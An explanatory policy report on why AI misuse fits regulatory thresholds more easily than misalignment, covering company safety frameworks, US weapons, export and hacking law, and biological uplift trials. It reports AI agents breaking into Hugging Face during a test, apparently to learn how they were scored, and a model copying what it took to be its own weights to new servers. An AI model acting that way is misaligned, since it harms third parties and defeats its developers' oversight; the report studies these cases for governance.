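# Why AI misuse is easier than misalignment to write into regulatory thresholds

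## What must a regulatory threshold contain, and why might misuse fit it better?

A regulatory threshold is a stated level of some quantity or finding at which a legal duty begins. A speed limit is an everyday example. Lawmakers have recently begun to write thresholds for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act sets one by the amount of computing used to train a model. California and New York enacted laws in 2025 that apply to large frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models (each law has its own definition). Companies also set thresholds in their own safety policies, which state what they will do once a model can do certain dangerous things. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

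These laws and policies have clearer triggers for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network than for a model that might act against its developer's intentions. A common explanation is that testers can measure how much a model helps with building a weapon, and lawyers can attach a duty to the result, but there is no agreed way to measure what a model tends to do.

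### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person does on purpose, using an AI system for added skill or speed. Bengio and colleagues report, based on AI companies' security analyses, that state-associated groups already use AI tools to assist their cyber operations.

Misalignment is a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers or users. In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated and judged in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* includes the incident among the company's published findings on misalignment. A simpler case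 comes from an older experiment, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The example here has to be hypothetical, such as a system that copies itself to servers its developer cannot reach and defeats every attempt to shut it down. In one laboratory study, a model did a small part of this when it copied to new servers what the researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

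Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: the system has the capability to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the chance to do so. A capability is what a system can do when it is given a task and tries. A propensity, or disposition, is what a system tends to do, and how often, across situations. Most locksmiths, for example, have the capability to burgle houses but no disposition to do it. Misalignment is a disposition, and loss of control is an outcome that a misaligned system might cause.

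Misuse and misalignment are hard to separate when a person tells an AI system to escape. Someone might do this out of malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, or emotional attachment to a particular system. The instruction would be misuse, but it could lead to loss of control. Whether the system is also misaligned depends on whose intentions count, since it would be obeying its user and defying its developer. In the reverse case, a would-be dictator builds an AI system to seize power, but the system does not follow orders. A reply to *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about risks to human survival ("x-risk"), classes this as an accident because the dictator's wishes stop mattering once the system ignores them.

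### The parts of a threshold

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, regulates vehicles on a stretch of road. The quantity is speed, and the cut-off is 55. A police officer tests a vehicle's speed with a radar gun. The driver's duty is to stay under the limit, and a traffic statute gives the officer the power to enforce it.

The purpose of a speed limit is safe driving, but a radar gun measures only speed. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, takes this example from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it can still be a better rule than "drive safely" because drivers can follow it and police can enforce it consistently. A drink-driving limit involves the same trade-off, using blood alcohol as a proxy for bad driving. "Drive safely" is closer to a duty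 of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, which has no fixed numerical trigger.

A badly chosen stand-in can defeat the rule. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred its parties from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but did not break the treaty, because they came down before completing a full circuit.

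An AI threshold could be set on training compute, capability or risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare the three in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easy to count and forecast but a poor guide to danger. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Estimates of risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, would be the best guide if they were reliable, and other industries use them. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk far too unreliable to use this way, and advise companies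 to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

Whatever the quantity, somebody has to be able to check it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes their commitments, which include the condition that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. The table below breaks two findings about a model into the same parts as the speed limit.

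| Part | "Helps a novice make a biological weapon" | "Is disposed to deceive its developer" |
|---|---|---|
| Thing regulated | A frontier model | A frontier model |
| Quantity measured | What a novice can achieve with the model, beyond what other tools allow | Empty: no agreed scale |
| Cut-off | "Meaningful" help with a known threat | Empty |
| Who tests | The developer, with outside experts | The developer and outside evaluators, using various tests |
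| Duty that follows | Add safeguards before release | Nothing to attach one to, though OpenAI reports some incidents voluntarily |
| Legal power | Frontier AI laws, plus older law on weapons | Frontier AI laws, in general terms |

The entries on biological weapons come mostly from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A model reaches the second of three tiers when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This tests for counterfactual uplift, the extra success or harm that an AI system makes possible compared with what the same people could do without it. "Meaningful" is less precise than a numerical speed limit, and uplift is not simple to measure, but testers at least know what they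 are looking for.

Finding that a model has reached a threshold triggers a duty. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. A "Critical" finding also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards. This wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the policy by August 2026.

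OpenAI, not a legislature, set these thresholds in its safety framework. California and New York require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for noncompliance, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI.

The same framework has tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. The fear there is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human input. The second tier covers a model that can reliably evade detection, and one of OpenAI's examples is a model that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". Because this is a capability, a model could reach the tier without ever deceiving anyone, and a model that deceived its developer often but clumsily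 could stay below it.

To fill the empty cells, someone would have to decide what counts as deception, which situations to test, and what rate of deception is too high. Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to assess how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory safeguards are justified. OpenAI's framework does set numbers for harm. It covers the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident, whether through loss of control or weapons. But the developer has to decide before the model is released, when there are no deaths to count.

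OpenAI faced both kinds of problem in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discussed the Hugging Face break-in alongside preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI could compare the evidence about Astra with a named level that already carried a duty, but it described the break-in simply as an incident.

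The rules in both columns regulate a model and put the burden on its developer. The malicious novice appears only in the testers' scenario, so the fact that misuse has an identifiable perpetrator matters less for a threshold on models than it does for criminal law. Some capability thresholds are actor-agnostic, meaning they apply whether a person or the AI system itself would use the capability. For example, OpenAI's highest tier for cyberattacks includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. A model with that capability meets the description whether a criminal or the model itself starts the attack.

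### The explanation and its rival

Legibility is how easily lawmakers can state a risk in legally testable terms, such as a known actor, a measurable quantity or an existing legal power. The forum essay *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* uses the word more loosely, for problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand. A minister might understand the risk of AI escaping human control without knowing how to write it into a bill.

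With the legal sense of the word, the explanation comes apart into three claims:

- Misuse is legible. Existing law reaches it, an identifiable person commits it, and testers can measure how much a model helps.
- Misalignment is not legible, because it concerns what a system is disposed to do, and there is no agreed measure of that.
- This difference in legibility caused the imbalance in policy.

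Each of these claims could be wrong independently of the others. If uplift turned out to be nearly as hard to measure as deception, misuse would be less legible than it looks, and its clearer triggers would need another explanation. Even if misuse is legible and misalignment is not, lawmakers could have focused on misuse for reasons unrelated to measurement. The causal claim is probably the hardest to test, because legibility depends partly on what people choose to work on. A government that funds years of research on measuring a risk may end up with a way to measure it.

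"Imbalance" here means that misuse has clearer triggers and more specific duties, not that companies ignore misalignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers misuse and misalignment together in its plans for public release. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from later that month, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. But a policy can discuss a danger at length without specifying what finding would require anyone to act.

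The rival explanation is that safety advocates and companies deliberately put misuse first because they expected politicians to take a terrorist with a chatbot more seriously than a machine that disobeys. On this account, the clear triggers and better measurements came later, to support a priority they had already set.

### Risks that belong to neither category

Both explanations assume that AI risks divide into misuse and something like accident. "Accident" covers any harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, so it includes both misalignment and ordinary malfunctions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Competition and institutions often contribute to the harm much earlier.

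Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate what they call structural risk with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Some structural risks involve no failure. On one reading of the First World War, which historians still dispute, the railways worked as intended, but their interlocking timetables pushed governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilization.

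The forum post against the "accident vs. misuse" dichotomy makes the complaint more angrily. It argues that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Several replies defend the distinction. One commenter points out that people are often blamed for accidents, as they were after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and adds that newcomers who hear about AI killing everyone tend to assume somebody ordered it, so a word for the other case is useful. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the post's main objection, which is to treating the two categories as a complete list.

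Structural risks are hard to write into thresholds because a threshold applies to a particular model, and the pressure to release a model before a rival does is not a property of any one model. Testing Uber's vision software would not have revealed why the brake was off. Raman and colleagues make the related point that capability thresholds leave out slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination and the decline of democratic norms. But under the structural view, misalignment has an identifiable actor, which it lacks under the legibility explanation. If a company releases a system that it had good reason to distrust, the company's conduct can be judged, and a duty of care could apply to that conduct even where no one can measure the system's disposition.

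## Which existing laws can be extended to AI misuse?

A person who uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen or break into a bank's network commits crimes that were defined long before chatbots existed, which is much of what people mean when they say that misuse fits existing law. But a regulatory threshold puts a duty on the developer, usually before anyone has committed a crime. A drafter who wants to build on weapons, export or computer-crime law therefore has to find a provision that can bind the company that made the model.

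### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, commits states never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents that have no peaceful justification, and to prohibit the same conduct on their territory. It has no inspectorate. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every UN member to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other private groups, and to control related materials, including at the border. Governments can cite both texts as a reason to legislate, but neither binds companies directly, so private parties' duties have to come from national statutes.

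In the United States, the main law against biological weapons is section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 1990 to implement the Biological Weapons Convention. The section makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. A language model is none of these, so the Department of Justice could prosecute its developer only for helping somebody else. Section 175 covers anyone who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization", but not someone who helps a lone individual. For that, prosecutors would need the general federal law on accomplices, which requires an intention to help the crime along.

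Two neighboring provisions require less proof. A person who knowingly possesses an agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies faces up to ten years in prison, even without proof of a plan to use it. Anyone who transfers a "select agent" to a person they have reasonable cause to believe is unregistered faces up to five. Select agents are dangerous pathogens and toxins on a federal list kept by the health and agriculture departments. The list is the nearest thing in weapons law to a threshold, because it names specific items, laboratories must register to hold them, and agencies check compliance. To extend this approach to AI, Congress would have to create a separate list for models and decide which test result puts a model on it.

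Weapons law mostly controls materials. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention focus more on prohibited chemicals and their precursors than on information about how toxic they are or how to make them. They reason that a newly designed toxin is dangerous only if someone can also produce and distribute it.

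Screening of DNA orders follows the same logic. Companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. In the United States, this practice developed largely through guidance and funding conditions. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and an executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace that framework. The duties fall on the supplier and the buyer, not on the developer of an AI model that designed the sequence.

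### Instructions and free speech

Section 842(p) of Title 18 comes closer to what a chatbot might do. It bans teaching someone to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject, if the person doing so has a guilty state of mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) recounts the ban's history. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online. The Senate approved a ban that June, but negotiators between the two chambers dropped it from three successive bills, partly because of free speech concerns. Congress passed a narrower version in 1999, as part of a bill for the relief of a single company. The ban is still in the recent edition of the Code reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §842*.

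To commit the offense, a person must either intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or know that the particular person receiving it intends to use it that way. "Any person" includes companies, and an organization can be fined up to $500,000.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he wants to bomb a courthouse, and it gives him instructions. The developer has arguably distributed the information. But it did not intend a bombing, and whether it knew of the user's intention is unclear, because his message reached its servers without any employee reading it. The case against the developer would be much stronger if an employee had read the conversation and left the account open. Monitoring can therefore increase a company's legal exposure, although a company that chooses not to look may also be liable, because courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge.

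Congress could not easily solve this by removing the mental element. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that government may punish advocacy of crime only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Lower courts have given less protection to instruction tied to a specific crime, and have upheld convictions for helping particular people file false tax returns or make illegal drugs. The Congressional Research Service concluded that Congress could prohibit instruction in violence only when the instructor intends, or knows with some specificity, that somebody will act on it.

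In a 2002 decision quoted in the same report, the Supreme Court said that government may not prohibit speech because it raises the chance of an unlawful act "at some indefinite future time". This matters for thresholds because counterfactual uplift measures that kind of increased chance. If courts regard a model's answers as protected speech, a law that punished the developer for those answers based on an uplift test would be vulnerable to challenge.

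Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at an early stage that it did. Federal courts have blocked election-deepfake laws in California and Hawaii on First Amendment grounds because the laws might deter parody and satire, according to *Mapping AI Policy*. A duty to test a model or guard its weights is probably less vulnerable to such challenges, since it regulates the company's conduct rather than the content of the model's answers.

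### Exports and the control on model weights

Export law has already applied directly to AI developers, at least formally. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the president to regulate technology exports, mainly through the Department of Commerce. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items and can require a license to export them.

In January 2025 the bureau added model weights to the list. Its "AI Diffusion Rule" was mostly about chips, but it also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains. This cut-off could rise as developers released larger open models, because a closed model was exempt if it took fewer operations to train than the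 most advanced model with published weights. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a company could determine how its model was classified by classifying it itself, relying on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute or the Department of Energy, or asking for an official ruling.

This control had most of what section 175 lacks for AI. It regulated a model, set a cut-off for a countable quantity, and required a license. It also relied less on state of mind. Criminal punishment under the export regulations requires a willful violation, but the government can impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking a rule.

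The rule had a large gap as a defense against misuse, because a company that published its weights needed no license. Anderljung and Hazell note that people who hold a model's weights can often disable its safeguards, and that in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, deleting a few lines of code was enough. The rule was better suited to keeping the most advanced closed models from rival states than to keeping a capable model from a terrorist.

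Commerce never enforced the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, although many people thought it had. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the auditors who work for Congress, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had told the auditors that the original rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department formally rescinded it. Exporters had to judge their own legal risk, and Pillsbury, a law firm, warned that the government has five years to act on export violations.

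The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the control on model weights, which had been law for 22 months, when it took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule removed classification 4E091.

The replacement regulates computing power. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips abroad if they have "knowledge" that a data center will use them to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains the danger with examples of what people would do with AI, such as developing weapons, spying and spreading disinformation.

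Knowledge is defined more broadly under the export regulations than under section 842(p). It includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer from a company's conscious disregard of the facts. The regulations also restrict Americans from performing services that they know may assist a biological weapons program anywhere in the world, even if nothing crosses a border. This restriction could cover a developer who kept serving a customer after learning that the customer was making a biological weapon, but it would not cover one who knew only that some unidentified user might someday do so.

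Export controls are also weak when people use a model through a website. The bureau has long held that no export occurs when foreigners use software hosted on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the November rule narrows this position without overturning it. A control on weights would therefore not restrict most use of a hosted chatbot, including use by someone overseas who intends harm.

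Export law would need less change than the other laws discussed here to bind a developer again. Commerce could put weights back on the list by regulation, without a new act of Congress, though it could also remove them, as it did in November.

### Computer crime

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which the Justice Department enforces. Its central offense is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, and obtaining information. The Act also makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorization by knowingly transmitting code.

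The Supreme Court narrowed the test of authorization in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a license-plate database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose, and the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. The test is whether a person may enter that part of the system, regardless of motive. This is workable for a user who sends an AI agent into a hospital's network, since neither has a right to enter it.

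The developer of the agent is much harder to hold liable. It accessed nothing itself, and prosecutors would again have to prove intent to convict it as an accomplice or conspirator. Victims can sue under the act, but in 2001 Congress expressly barred claims under it for the negligent design or manufacture of software, the kind of claim that would best fit an AI developer.

In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to supply a tool *believing* that it is likely to be used for hacking, even if the supplier does not want the hacking to happen. If courts applied this rule loosely to general-purpose AI, it would be severe, because a developer with a million customers can be fairly sure that at least one is a criminal. *Mapping AI Policy* illustrates the underlying difficulty with an electric motor, whose safety depends on the machine around it. Similarly, the ability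 to find security flaws helps both attackers and defenders who want to patch those flaws.

The table compares the American provisions as they stood in December 2026.

| | Biological weapons | Exports | Computer crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is regulated | Makers, holders and transferors of agents; people who give weapons instruction | Exporters, and Americans who assist weapons programs | People who break into or damage computers |
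| Mental state | Knowledge or intent; "reasonable cause to believe" for some transfers | None for civil penalties on listed items; knowledge for controls on end use | Intentional access or intentional damage |
| Who holds the power | Justice Department; health and agriculture departments for select agents | Commerce Department | Justice Department; victims in civil suits |
| Change needed to bind a developer | A new duty or offense for supplying a model | A regulation relisting weights | A new offense or duty, or repeal of the bar on design claims |

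Existing laws already cover people who misuse AI, but they mostly don't cover the developers. Because these laws reflect agreement about which outcomes should be unlawful, nobody drafting an AI bill has to argue for banning homemade pathogens or break-ins at power companies, and a threshold can refer to those harms in a few words. The duty to test a model before release, or to add safeguards when it fails, has to come from outside these older statutes.

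### When no human intended the act

The outcomes that these laws forbid can also occur when nobody intends them. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is the kind of intrusion that the hacking statute is meant to punish. If no employee meant them to do so, it is hard to say who committed the crime.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Federal statutes generally define a "person" to include individuals, companies and other associations, and an AI system is none of these. OpenAI is a person, but a company's criminal intent normally comes from the people who work for it, and here none of them may have had that intent. The act also punishes reckless damage, but only when it results from intentional unauthorized access, so carelessness in containing the agents would not be enough to make the company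 guilty.

An old rule lets prosecutors charge people for crimes they commit through someone else. Under section 2 of Title 18, a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. This covers a criminal who tricks an innocent courier into carrying a bomb, and it would probably cover one who instructs an AI agent to steal files. The rule requires that the person willed the act, so it does not cover a developer whose system does something the developer did not intend.

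The weapons statutes produce a similar result. If an agent running a laboratory's equipment makes a dangerous toxin that nobody asked for, the laboratory does not knowingly possess it until somebody notices. From then on, keeping a quantity with no peaceful justification would be an offense, but the law does not cover the hours in which the agent was making it.

Legislatures chose to create this obstacle, and they have sometimes chosen differently. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse. He had neither caused nor wanted the infestation, but he had the authority to prevent it. Courts are reluctant to read serious felonies this way unless Congress clearly tells them to, and they would be just as reluctant to imprison an AI executive on this basis. They are less reluctant when the penalty is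 a fine or the law imposes a licensing duty. California's frontier law instead treats certain conduct by a model as if a human had done it. A victim might also sue for negligence, which doesn't require proof that anyone intended harm.

Rules that regulate dangerous items, regardless of anyone's intent, already handle both misuse and misalignment fairly well. A company that screens a DNA order for dangerous sequences will find one whether a terrorist or a malfunctioning agent placed the order, though checking the customer may help less with the agent. If the export control on model weights had survived, a system that copied itself to a foreign server would have sent a listed item abroad without a license. The Commerce Department would still have had to decide whether a company "exports" something that leaves without its consent, but it would not have needed to show what the system was trying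 to do.

A threshold on developers can also work this way, because a finding about a model triggers it and nobody has to prove a guilty mind.

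## How is the extra danger from AI misuse measured, and does it yield a usable threshold?

For biological weapons, a developer's duty is usually triggered by a finding about counterfactual uplift, the extra ability that a model gives people. Analysts convert this uplift into expected harm to compare it with other dangers or with a figure in a statute.

### Expected harm

An estimate of expected harm needs three numbers: how many attacks people attempt each year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P), and the harm from each success (H). The harm that AI adds is the product of the three with AI, minus the same product without it:

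extra harm = (N × P × H with AI) − (N × P × H without AI)

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this formula to compare the policies of different AI companies.

In an invented example, people without AI make 10 attempts a year at some kind of attack, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each success kills 1,000 people. Expected deaths are 10 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 100 a year. With AI, people make 12 attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, so expected deaths rise by 260 to 360 a year. If AI had only added the two attempts without improving the odds, the increase would have been 20. If it had only improved the odds of the original 10 attempts, the increase would have been 200. The other 40 deaths come from the two added attempts also having better odds.

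A trial with volunteers can estimate the change in P, but not how many more people would attempt an attack, which is hard to observe by any method. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Such monitoring finds suspicious use, but a scientist whose work could support a weapon has not necessarily tried to make one.

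The 260 deaths are an average that no actual year would match. In the example with AI, there is about a 69% chance that a year passes with no successful attack and no deaths, and in the remaining years at least 1,000 people die. State laws in California and New York apply instead to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. An attack that kills 1,000 exceeds that threshold with or without AI, but AI raises the chance of at least one such attack in a year from about 10% to about 31%. The average can also overstate the kind of danger these laws address. A model that led to 300 extra murders a year, each with one victim, would add more expected deaths than the model in the example, but none of those murders would meet the 50-person threshold. To connect the two measures, a legislature would have to say what yearly probability of a 50-person incident is too high, and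 the state laws give no such number.

### Why better information may not be enough

A biological attack has several stages, from planning to release, and fails if any stage fails. Its chance of success is therefore the chance of completing the first stage, times the chance of completing the second once the first is done, and so on.

Suppose an attack has a planning stage with a 20% chance of success and three physical stages with a 10% chance each. The whole attack then succeeds one time in 5,000. Perfect advice on planning would raise that stage's chance to 100% and the overall chance to one in 1,000, which is the most that better planning could achieve. If AI instead doubled the chance of success at each physical stage, the overall chance would rise to one in 625, so modest help with the hands-on work would increase the danger more than perfect planning advice.

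A threshold can be set on the relative increase in an attacker's chance of success or on the chance itself, and the choice affects what it covers. Perfect planning advice multiplies the chance of success by five, so it would trigger a rule that applied whenever a model doubled that chance, but not one that applied when the chance reached one in 500.

Anterola and colleagues use this structure for biological attacks and judge that the hardest stages at present are mostly physical or depend on practical skill. They give two reasons not to rely too much on these obstacles. First, some stages can be completed in more than one way, and an attacker who can try two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 19% chance of getting through. Second, laboratory automation may turn physical work into something closer to following instructions, so they treat the protection from hard physical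 stages as temporary.

### What the trials found

The first controlled trials found little evidence of extra danger. RAND, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with 100 people, the gains in accuracy were too small to be statistically significant. Both organizations published in 2024 and tested models from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

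Planning an attack on paper also leaves out the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested laboratory performance directly with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a laboratory but no protocols. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet with AI blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous requests.

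Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI did seem to help people get further before they failed, as the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to order, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

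Novices did far better with AI when all the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the test sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

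This design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed, non-random order, while the other 47 each worked in one condition. Still, the assignment method alone is unlikely to explain an effect of that size. The more likely reason for the gap between the two trials is that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests. A fourfold gain in accuracy on written problems improves some stages of an attack and may leave others almost unchanged. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, when both trials were running, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of this size with the models of late 2026.

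Gupta and colleagues ran a larger planning exercise for Amazon, with 527 participants who had some scientific training but no expertise. One group planned an attack with a pre-release model from the start, another used only a search engine, and a third began with a search engine and then revised its plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The researchers had decided in advance to call uplift "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans.

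Only the radiological plans met that test. For biological weapons there was no material uplift, even though experts rated the instructions in 19% of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level or better. In all four domains, the share of expert-level ratings was high enough to meet the study's separate test of instruction quality, so a rule based on that test alone would have covered them all. Amazon added safeguards for the radiological risk, and the revised model no longer exceeded the limits when Gupta and colleagues tested it again. Their study comes closest to a working threshold on uplift, with a cut-off and a duty to act when a model exceeded it. But nobody carried out the plans, so the grades depend on experts' judgment of what would have happened.

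Anthropic has used a doubling of participants' scores as its own numerical signal. In its trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 raised scores 1.82 times and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97 times, according to Anterola and colleagues. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials had few participants and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. Gupta and colleagues list a figure of 2.53 for Opus 4, evidently from a different trial, which would put that model above a doubling.

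The laboratory trial was too small to show whether the models doubled the chance of success. Although 153 people took part for eight weeks, the 95% confidence interval for completing the core sequence ran from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.62 times that rate. By a standard calculation, detecting a doubling from a completion rate of 6.6% would take at least 500 participants. A company that releases a new model every few months cannot run a trial that large for each one.

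Human trials are rarer for hacking. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) reports that AI agents made it easier for novices to start on hacking exercises, but it was a case study of learning, not a controlled trial. For cyberattacks, testers mostly give the model a target and see how far it gets on its own.

### How companies word their thresholds

Anterola and colleagues collected the thresholds of three leading companies as they stood in spring 2026. The table paraphrases them.

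| Company and tier | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | None |
| Anthropic, upper | Significantly helps more capable groups cause damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
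| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the full engineering work without a human | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a human, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

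The three lower biological thresholds describe much the same situation, in which a person with modest skills gets substantial help with a known kind of weapon. None specifies how much help is too much. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High threshold leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm but gives no figure for "severe".

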